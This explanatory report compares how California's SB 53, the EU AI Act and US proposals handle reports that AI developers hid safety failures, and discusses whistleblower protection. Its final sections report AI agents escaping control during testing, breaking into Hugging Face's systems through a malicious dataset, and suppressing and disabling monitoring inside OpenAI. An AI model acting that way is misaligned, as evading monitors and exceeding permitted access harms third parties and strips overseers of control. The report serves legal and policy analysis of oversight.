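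Cal OES can choose whether to review an outsider's allegation and whether to pass it to other state agencies, the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government. Before passing it on, Cal OES must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The Attorney General can then decide whether to sue. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Cal OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law. If a developer's silence is dangerous but lawful, both offices could therefore receive an allegation about it and have no obvious next step.

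Several of the violations that carry a penalty could involve a cover-up. A large developer can be fined for failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, failing to publish a required document, or breaking its own framework. A company has a defence to the charge of misleading the public if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Evidence of what a manager knew on the day the company published a reassuring statement therefore helps to rebut that defence as well as to establish the concealment.

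Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty applies only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without owing the penalty. The maximum fine is modest even for large developers, at 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company just above the threshold. California may have more recourse under other laws. Its November suit against OpenAI alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

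SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a violation of the Act or a serious danger directly to the Attorney General. This route suits a charge of concealment better than the portal does, because hiding a reportable incident is itself a violation and the employee can report it as one. SB 53 prescribes no form for such a disclosure and doesn't require the Attorney General to review it. Covered employees may use the state's existing whistleblower hotline. An older section of the Labor Code requires the Attorney General to refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine the report.

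SB 53 also protects a covered employee's disclosures to a federal authority, but the Institute for Law & AI found that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

SB 53's clearest follow-up requirement falls on the developer accused of concealment. A large developer must run an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously, and must update the reporter every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. An employee who suspects a cover-up may not trust this channel, but if she uses it and nothing happens, the company will find it hard to claim later that its leaders had never heard of the failure. She can also cite her internal report as a fact in a later report to the state.

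### What outsiders can learn about the results

California's public records exemption for incident reports also applies to internal-use assessments and covered employees' reports. The Legislature exempted these documents because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident if it became public. That is a fair reason to withhold the details of an unfixed security flaw, but the exemption also means that an employee who hears nothing back cannot use a records request to find out whether anyone read her report.

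From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents. The duty covers only incidents the office has reviewed, so SB 53 does not require it to mention reports from the public that it received but did not review. The Attorney General's annual report on covered employees' disclosures has the same limit. The State of California's register entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gave the first due date and listed no filed report as of August 2026. Neither office appears to have published a count of reports received.

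The omission matters because legislators would need the number of reports received, the number reviewed, and some measure of how many in each group stated their factual basis to know whether weak reports are crowding out strong ones. Cal OES could voluntarily include those totals in its first report without naming a developer or a reporter.

Newsom has asked for broad changes to the law. He issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) in September, after the agent break-outs. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he wanted advice on outside safety evaluators, independent verification of safety frameworks, a "kill switch" and requiring developers to report loss-of-control incidents. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the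 resulting plan, which recommends mandatory state standards, independent oversight, a power to order emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. CalMatters reported that the plan would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. These are proposals, and legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on December 7.

A wider definition would help outsiders even if Cal OES kept its discretion over their reports. If an agent broke into a company's servers, the company could briefly explain why the event qualified, without making an argument about catastrophic risk. The shorter deadline is less clearly useful to outsiders. An honest developer may still be working out what happened two days after finding a strange connection in a log, so more late reports would look like concealment to an employee who knew only that the deadline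 had passed.

### The EU's routes, by type of reporter

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, splits supervision between national and EU authorities. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are safe and lawful, oversee most AI systems. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under those rules, developers of the models with the greatest potential for harm, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Such a developer would therefore violate the Act by hiding a serious incident. Outsiders have different ways to report that violation, depending on who they are.

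Article 85 allows any person or organisation with "grounds to consider" that someone has infringed the Act to complain to a national market surveillance authority. It doesn't list what a complaint must contain, so it doesn't require complainants to state their grounds. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance and handle it under its own procedures. This only requires the authority to weigh the complaint as information, so it could comply by noting the complaint, comparing it with other signs of trouble, and deciding to inspect a different company.

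Article 85 has a second weakness for complaints against model developers, because the national authority cannot itself enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can ask the Commission to use its powers where that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. If a campaign group in Paris accused an American developer of hiding a model's escape, the French authority would have to decide whether to ask the Commission, which would then decide whether to act.

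**Downstream providers** are companies that build an AI system on somebody else's model, such as a firm that sells a legal research tool based on Claude. Article 89 gives them a right to complain that the model's developer has infringed the Act. Of the provisions discussed here, it is the closest to a factual-basis requirement for outsiders. The complaint must be "duly reasoned" and must give a point of contact for the developer, describe the relevant facts, identify the provisions concerned, and explain why the complainant thinks the developer infringed them. The complainant may add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself.

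That list includes the claim, the facts and the inference, but not the fourth element of a stated basis, which is how the complainant knows the facts. The omission matters little when a company complains about how a model behaved in its own product, because the source is obvious. It matters more when the company says the developer knew about a failure, since its account might come from an email, a former employee or a rumour at a conference. Requiring complainants to identify legal provisions suits these companies better than it would suit an engineer, because they must comply with the Act themselves and can be expected to know it.

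Article 89 sets out what a reasoned complaint must contain, but not what the AI Office must do with it. If lawmakers copied it elsewhere, reporters would have to meet a factual-basis requirement without the benefit that justifies it, which is an assurance that an adequate report will be reviewed.

The AI Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must give the developer's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Concealment alone is not a ground for an alert. If the panel learned that a developer had hidden a test result, it could use the result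 as evidence, but it would have to argue that the model posed such a risk or met the conditions for classification.

Articles 18 and 19 of the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/454 add procedural rules. The panel decides on an alert by majority vote, so one expert's suspicion is not enough. An alert also remains incomplete until requested information arrives. This is gentler than rejecting a thinly supported alert, and it tells the experts what is missing. However, the developer may hold the missing information, so an alert about a concealed failure could stay incomplete because of the concealment. To help with this, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, provided that it substantiates the request.

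The Commission does not have to review even a complete alert. After informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, it "may" use its powers to assess the matter. The drafters seem to have wanted an expert warning to be politically hard to dismiss, while leaving the Commission free not to pursue it.

**Whistleblowers.** Article 87 applies the EU's general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, to infringements of the AI Act. The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former employees, and sets its own test for protecting them from retaliation. It places much firmer duties on the authority that receives a report than Article 85 does. A national authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently, and give the reporter feedback within three months, or six in justified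 cases. The directive defines follow-up as action to assess whether the allegations are accurate and, where relevant, to deal with the breach, so the duty to follow up is in effect a duty to review.

The directive does not require a report to contain a set list of facts or sources, and information on a breach can include "reasonable suspicions". Member states can let authorities close a report if, after assessing it, they find that the breach is clearly minor or that the report repeats an earlier one without meaningful new information. Member states can also let authorities deal with serious breaches first when many reports arrive. Each member state decides whether its authorities have to accept anonymous reports.

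These duties bind national authorities. The directive's deadlines therefore don't apply to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, even though the office is the body that can act against the developer of a general-purpose model. In November 2025 the office opened a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a model provider. They can write in any official EU language and any relevant format, and can stay anonymous while they receive updates and answer the office's questions through an encrypted inbox. An official who receives a report that doesn't explain its basis can therefore ask the writer how they know, which may not be possible through the California portal. But the AI Act does not require the office to review reports sent through the tool.

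In Europe, whether an authority had to review the engineer's report would therefore depend on which rules she said her employer had broken. If they were the rules for an AI system that a national authority supervises, that authority would have to assess her allegation and tell her the outcome. But if her report concerned the general-purpose model underlying the system, the office with the power to investigate could decline to do so.

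### New York, Illinois and Congress

Two other states have passed laws that CalMatters describes as similar to SB 53. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores built New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on the California law. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois then passed Senate Bill 315, which KTVU calls the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

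An audit can start an outside examination without anyone having to state a basis for suspecting the company. An auditor who asks for every test run abandoned since the last visit might find the May evaluation even if no employee dared to mention it. Audits cannot fully replace reports, because the auditor has to know what to ask for, and a tip that names a month and a team can lead the auditor to records that a routine audit would have skipped. California has begun to build something comparable with Senate Bill 813, which Newsom signed in September and which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety.

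Congress had not enacted a counterpart by then, and Newsom's executive order cites its "inaction" as a reason for the state to proceed.

### The routes compared

The table covers the California and EU routes. "Must state" means what the law requires the report to contain, which can be less than a sensible reporter would include.

| Route | Who may report | What the report must state | Is review compulsory? |
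|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, developer's report to Cal OES | Frontier developers | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Yes |
| SB 53, public report to Cal OES | Any member of the public | The form covers the same four items; the law sets no consequence for a gap | No; Cal OES "may" review |
| SB 53, disclosure to the Attorney General | Covered employees | No prescribed contents | No, though the Attorney General must refer hotline calls |
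| AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or organisation with grounds to consider that an infringement occurred | No prescribed contents | No; the national authority must take the complaint into account |
| AI Act, Article 87, report to a national authority | People who learned of the breach through work | No prescribed contents; reasonable suspicions can suffice | Yes, with exceptions such as clearly minor or repetitive reports |
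| AI Office whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a model provider | Any relevant format | No duty in the AI Act |
| AI Act, Article 89 | Downstream providers | Developer's contact point, facts, provisions concerned, reasons for alleging an infringement | Article 89 states no duty |
| AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel, by majority vote | Developer's contact point, facts, reasons for the alert | No; the Commission "may" use its powers |

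## What protects the person who reports

Protecting a reporter is decided separately from reviewing her report, and on different evidence. A court hearing a retaliation case considers what she believed when she sent the report and why, even if she left most of her reasons out of it. Suppose the engineer who read the transcript in March writes only "they are hiding an escaped agent" to California's Attorney General, and an official closes the message without a review. If her employer finds out and fires her, she can still tell the court about the transcript and her team leader's instruction, and a judge may well find that she had good reason for what she wrote.

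SB 53 gives an outside evaluator no claim if the developer cancels her contract after she reports to the state, even if she sent complete logs and the state opened a review.

### Two tests of belief in SB 53

SB 53 sets a lower standard for using a company's internal channel than for protection from retaliation. To use the channel, an employee must believe "in good faith", meaning honestly, that her information points to a serious danger or a violation. To have a claim if the company punishes her, she needs "reasonable cause to believe" it, so her grounds must be ones a reasonable person would accept. The Institute for Law & AI points out this gap. Someone who anonymously submits an honest hunch has used the channel properly, but she has no claim under this part of the statute if the company identifies her and retaliates. An employee whose hunch is that "the May evaluation ended early and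 nobody will say why" could be in this position.

Her belief also has to be about one of two things. The first is that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules. An employee who reports that her company hid a critical safety incident needs reasonable cause to believe the company didn't report it, but she often can't see what it filed. The Institute for Law & AI suggests this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, since staff who know won't send mistaken complaints to the Attorney General.

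The second alternative is that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee might need it if an agent escaped without hurting anyone and the company broke no rule by keeping quiet. But the danger must be on the scale of the statute's catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI expects this threshold to deter people from reporting, because nobody can estimate the likely toll of a new kind of failure with much confidence. It contrasts the threshold with New York's whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person.

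Only "covered employees", whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, can rely on the second alternative. A court may have to decide who qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI's broadest reading includes anyone with some responsibility for information security, while its narrowest includes only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but not reports of dangers that break no law.

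Protection also depends on where the report goes. SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Cal OES is not on that list, although the general law protects employees who report violations to any government agency. An engineer who uses the Cal OES portal is therefore protected if she reasonably believes that her managers are breaking the law, but probably not if she believes only that the escape was dangerous. Neither belief clearly protects her if she goes to a newspaper.

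California's protection is fairly strong for employees who qualify. An employee must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues into silence. If she wins, the judge can also award her legal fees. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum fine for failing to report an incident. The Institute for Law & AI thinks such a small fine will not deter a large developer, though the threat of damages might.

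### Evaluators and contractors

California's Labor Code protects employees, which leaves out most contractors. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are really employees. Evaluation firms can't make that argument, and SB 53 doesn't protect them for making a report or helping a government investigation.

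The lack of protection for those who help investigators could weaken reviews that begin with someone else's report. If an engineer says that her company left a failed test out of its release report, the official would naturally ask the outside firm that ran the test, which would risk its contract by answering. Evaluators can usually describe a failure more precisely than anyone else outside the company, so they could easily meet a requirement to state the basis for a report, but in California they would give those details without protection.

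### The EU directive and the federal bill

The EU's whistleblower directive uses a similar test of belief but covers many more people. Article 6 protects a reporter who had reasonable grounds to believe, at the time of her report, that her information was true and concerned a breach the directive covers. She keeps that protection if she was honestly mistaken, and her motives don't matter. The directive covers contractors and people who work for a developer's suppliers, which should include many evaluators. It also covers relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI regards the lack of similar protection for relatives in SB 53 as a real deterrent to reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI.

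Under Article 6, people who report to EU bodies also qualify for protection under the same conditions as people who report to national authorities. Someone who tells the AI Office about a concealed failure can therefore qualify even though the AI Act doesn't require the office to review the report.

Article 23 requires member states to penalise people who *knowingly* report false information. Someone who honestly reports a suspicion based on very little evidence may not qualify for protection under Article 6, but she has not committed the Article 23 offence. SB 53 has no equivalent penalty for reporters. Such a penalty deters liars without requiring more detail from everyone else, although it is difficult to prove what someone knew.

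In the United States, the main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect people who report what they reasonably believe to be an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". Vulnerabilities are lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. Violations are breaches of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to the public. Neither category explicitly mentions concealment, but an employee could argue that a company that hid an escape had failed to respond appropriately to it.

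The bill does not require the danger to reach SB 53's catastrophic threshold, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, prefer the bill for that reason. They say it is unclear whether current law would protect an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. Their comparison leaves out SB 53's separate protection for reports of violations. California's law is weaker than the bill on reports of danger, but because of that separate protection it is not necessarily weaker on reports of concealment.

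According to Legal 500, the bill covers independent contractors as well as current and former employees. Sayidali and colleagues instead describe contractor protection as an improvement in a nearly identical proposal. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced that proposal in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill quickly unless a senator objects. The bill was still pending on November 5, Legal 500 reports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's may have been one of them. The defence bill may offer a better chance, since Congress treats it as a bill it has to pass.

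### What a stated basis costs an insider

A reporter would rather stay unidentified than have a right to sue after being dismissed, but explaining how she knows makes her easier to identify. Suppose 40 people at a developer know that a model evaded its monitor, 12 of them can open the transcript, and five attended the meeting where a manager said to leave the test out of the report. A report that doesn't explain how its author knows could have come from any of the 40. If the author says she read the transcript and heard the manager, she must belong to both smaller groups, which might overlap by only two people. Each fact may look harmless by itself, so a reporter can easily misjudge how much she has revealed.

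Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, cite an argument by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel that a formal promise of anonymity may protect people little in practice, because few people know about the misconduct. Chassang and Padró i Miquel also show that an investigator whose actions depend too closely on reports exposes the reporter. If a state office asks a developer for records only when an employee has complained, the developer can infer from the request that someone complained, even if it names nobody. A rule that makes review compulsory would strengthen that inference. The office could weaken it by asking for every evaluation from May, not only the one on May 14, and by making some requests when nobody has complained.

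SB 53 does little to stop a company from identifying a reporter. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to identify people who use the internal channel, particularly if they open it only to covered employees, and notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. It adds that SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General or Cal OES to keep a reporter's identity confidential. Either office must consider certain risks before passing a report to other parts of government, but the risk to the reporter is not among them. The Attorney General does have to protect covered employees' confidentiality in the annual report on their disclosures. The EU directive gives reporters more protection, since authorities generally may not reveal a reporter's identity, or information that others could use to deduce it, without her consent, though there are exceptions for investigations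 and court proceedings.

Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle to reporting. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

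SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making reports that the law protects. A covered employee with reasonable cause for her belief can therefore tell the Attorney General which transcript she read, regardless of her contract. Contractors and evaluators can't rely on this prohibition. Federal trade secret law gives anyone immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only if the sole purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers only trade secrets, while a confidentiality agreement may cover far more.

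Asking an insider to describe what she saw puts her at much less risk than asking her for documents, especially in California, where SB 53 protects an employee for "disclosing" information but doesn't specify whether she may copy a log and take it home. The EU directive is clearer. It generally shields reporters from liability for how they obtained information unless they committed a separate crime to get it. An office that asks for a description can reduce the risk further by keeping it from the developer. The office needs to know how she learned of the failure so it can decide which records to request, but it doesn't have to tell the developer why it chose them.

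### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

A lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, illustrates what a dismissed employee has to allege. Kim joined in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. He alleges that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safety mechanisms he wanted for the chatbot Grok, even though Musk expected proper safety testing. He says that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

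Kim sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in a California state court in June 2026, alleging retaliation and wrongful discharge, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. No ruling or public reply appears to have been reported since, so these remain Kim's allegations.

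In a retaliation case like this one, the employee must allege that he made a legally protected report, that the company punished him, and that the report contributed to the punishment. SB 53 was not yet in force when Kim lost his job, and the general whistleblower law protects reports of illegality, not of danger alone. That may explain why his lawsuit alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts".

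The timing of Kim's dismissal is the most useful reported evidence that he was fired for his complaints, though an employer can nearly always offer another explanation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. California law helps employees in such disputes by requiring the employer to prove its explanation once the employee has shown that her complaint played a part in the firing.

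To win a retaliation case, Kim does not have to show that Grok harmed anyone or that xAI concealed a failure. An official deciding whether to review a report of concealment would want to know which test failed, how it failed and who suppressed the result. The reported allegations include none of these details because Kim's suit doesn't need them. An engineer who gave an official all of them might still lose a retaliation case if she couldn't connect her dismissal to her report.

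### An experiment on easy and strict protection

SB 53, the directive and the federal bill all protect people who reasonably believe what they report. *Whistle-Blower Protection*, an early version of research by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017), called such rules "belief-based" and contrasted them with "fact-based" rules, which protect a reporter only after an investigation or a court has established that she was right. Its example of a strict regime was Germany before the directive, where several courts refused to reverse the dismissal of a geriatric nurse who had truthfully reported her employer. She had to go to the European Court of Human Rights for protection. "Fact-based" here describes the condition for protection, not what a report must contain.

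Their laboratory experiment, later published in the *European Economic Review*, had 648 participants, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. They played 30 rounds in groups of four, each with an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander who made no decisions. The employer could break a rule for profit, at the bystander's expense. The employee saw what the employer had done and could send a report. The prosecutor saw only whether a report had arrived, and could pay to investigate, which always revealed the truth. The employer could then dismiss the employee, unless a rule prevented it. About half the employees were less productive than a replacement would have been, so their employers had a reason to dismiss them even without a report. These employees had a reason to report falsely if a report would save their jobs.

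The experimenters varied how an employee could earn protection. This table gives the main results.

| | No protection | Any report earns protection | Report must lead to an investigation | Investigation must find misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
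| Less productive employees who reported when nothing had happened | 23% | 81% | 72% | 19% |
| More productive employees who reported when nothing had happened | 14% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 54% | 76% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |

When protection was easy to get, employees filed more true reports and many more false ones, and prosecutors became less willing to investigate. As a result, 38 percent of misconduct went undetected, compared with 29 percent when employees had no protection. Employers did not misbehave less. In the published abstract, Mechtenberg and colleagues attribute the disappointing results mainly to the prosecutors' reluctance.

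Some of that reluctance was sensible. A prosecutor who investigated lost 10 points if the employer had broken the rule and 20 if not. One who did nothing lost 20 points if the employer had broken the rule and none if not. If *p* is the probability that a report is true, investigating loses 20 − 10*p* points on average and doing nothing loses 20*p*, so investigating loses fewer points only when *p* is above two-thirds. Without protection, 71 percent of reports were true, so a prosecutor who cared only about points should have investigated them. With easy protection, only 58 percent were true, so the same prosecutor should have done nothing.

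The strict rule removed most of the false reports, and 76 percent of the remaining reports were true. Yet prosecutors investigated no more often than under the third rule, and less often than with no protection, when reports were slightly less reliable. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how reliable reports are once they know that the reporter can gain from them.

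The 2017 version, based on 600 participants, concluded that fact-based protection led to better outcomes. The 2020 manuscript drops that conclusion and warns that its strict rule is not a policy recommendation. In the game, an investigation immediately settled whether a report was right, but a real employee may wait a long time for a court to decide.

The percentages shouldn't be applied to AI developers. Protection in the game was absolute, but in California it is mostly a right to sue, so an underperforming employee has much less reason to invent a report. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports in real workplaces, where making one can damage a career. The employees in the game also knew whether their employer had broken the rule. Someone at an AI company usually has to infer concealment from part of the evidence, so many incorrect reports would be honest mistakes.

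The experiment also cannot show whether a stated basis would help, because every report was the same yes-or-no signal. Employees who had seen misconduct could not give any more detail than those who had made it up. Mechtenberg and colleagues list the standard of proof for starting an investigation among the questions that still need research. Checkable details would probably have made the prosecutors more willing to act on true reports, since a liar would have had to invent them and risk being caught. If so, lawmakers could keep protection easy to get and use the stated basis to help officials choose which reports to review.

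A fact-based rule would work particularly badly at AI companies. The prosecutor in the game always learned the truth, but an official investigating a developer may not. An engineer could report a real escape accurately and still lose her protection because the company no longer had the logs.

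## When the developer holds the evidence

The main objection to requiring a stated basis is that the better a developer hides a failure, the less anyone else can say about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a hidden failure independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it with facts an official could check. If *n* people know, the chance of at least one such report is 1 − 0.95^*n*, or about 87 percent when 40 people know and 23 percent when five do. A developer could therefore make such a report much less likely by restricting access to the transcripts, without threatening anyone.

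But a lower threshold won't produce a report if nobody outside a small circle of loyal managers suspects anything. The requirement matters only for people who suspect concealment and are willing to report it, but can't give an official anything to check. The strength of the objection depends on how many such people there are, and nobody has counted them. The public cases of 2026 at least show which facts outsiders could get, and when.

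### Reports built from published documents

The Midas Project, a watchdog group founded by Tyler Johnston, has made two sets of allegations against OpenAI under SB 53. The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal system for classifying risks. The framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

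OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it called the wording "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had set out this reading in the safety report that accompanied the model. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

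The Midas Project answered that one of OpenAI's earlier, less advanced models already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, so the company could not be sure that the new one lacked that ability. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also rejected OpenAI's explanation, saying the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

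The second set of allegations, in September, concerned a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to comply with SB 53. Forlini reports that it commits the company to assessing each new model for risks in four categories (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and giving it a tier from one to three in each. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards, the safety documents published with each model, did not mention the tiers and had no sections for the four categories. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year.

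OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices matched specific regulations. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework does not assess loss of control, the risk that worried people most after the summer's escapes.

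Neither side disputes that the tiers are missing from the system cards. The claim that their absence breaks SB 53 remains an allegation, as does the claim about GPT-5.3-Codex. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. There appears to have been no public finding on either set of allegations since then, and press accounts of the state's November lawsuit describe claims about escaped agents, not missing tiers.

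Both sets of allegations compare a published promise with a published record, so the reporter can name the developer, the model and the date, quote the promise, and point to what is missing from the record. An official with the same documents can check all this without contacting the company. These reports would satisfy almost any stated-basis requirement, even though nobody at the Midas Project had inside access to OpenAI.

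The method fails when the published record lacks the necessary evidence. The February dispute came to depend on whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods, and the best evidence was in OpenAI's own tests and its experts' judgments. The watchdog could offer only an inference from an older model. In September, the missing tiers could have meant that OpenAI made no assessment, that it made one and considered its other publications sufficient, or that it made one and disliked the result. A reader of the system cards can't tell which, and only the last explanation clearly involves hiding a safety problem.

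An escape during testing would be even harder to find this way. Readers noticed the missing tiers because the framework had led them to expect tiers. A system card that leaves out an escape looks complete if nobody outside the company has heard of the escape. Under a strict requirement, an office could therefore have to review a steady supply of well-supported reports about missing paperwork, yet be free to ignore a vague but accurate warning about an escape.

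### An attack without a known attacker

Hugging Face was in a much better position than any watchdog in July 2026, because the agents had broken into its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out an entire intrusion, which the company had detected earlier that week. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) added that the agents had taken tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. They had uploaded a malicious dataset and exploited weaknesses in the system that processes such data.

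This is strong first-hand evidence of an intrusion, from a technically expert victim. But Hugging Face did not know which AI model had powered the agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. It did not even know whether the attacker had used a commercial model or one that anyone can download and run. OpenAI announced on July 21 that the agents were its own. One of the two models OpenAI had been testing was not public, according to CBS News, so Hugging Face would have had little chance of recognising it from its behaviour.

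On July 16, the victim could have described the attack in detail but could not have named the developer. If review were compulsory only when a report named the developer, an official could have declined to review the best-documented AI incident of the year. A better rule would let a victim describe the system it encountered and make the office responsible for identifying the developer, for instance by asking the few companies capable of building such agents whether any of their own were unaccounted for.

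Hugging Face had no basis for alleging concealment either. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so there may have been nothing to conceal at that point. Even if OpenAI had overlooked earlier signs, as the state alleges, Hugging Face couldn't have known from its own servers what OpenAI's staff had seen on theirs.

### What California learned by asking

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack. At the end of September, his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving the company's models, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Some press accounts date the subpoena to October. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said at the time that the company would provide information about the incident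 and its response. He also said the company had notified affected organisations and published its findings, International Business Times UK reported.

The state sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance. It is asking the court to order changes to the company's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. Several allegations go well beyond the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General says that swarms of agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. According to the Associated Press, the complaint also refers to an OpenAI disclosure from early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

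The state says in its complaint that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company recently admitted this to the Attorney General's office. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. An agent can escape control without attacking anyone. The number also depends on what OpenAI counted as a loss of control and how much of its agents' activity it had checked.

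The state says this admission lacked the details needed to understand it. It alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office says it has not established how large the problem is because questions went unanswered.

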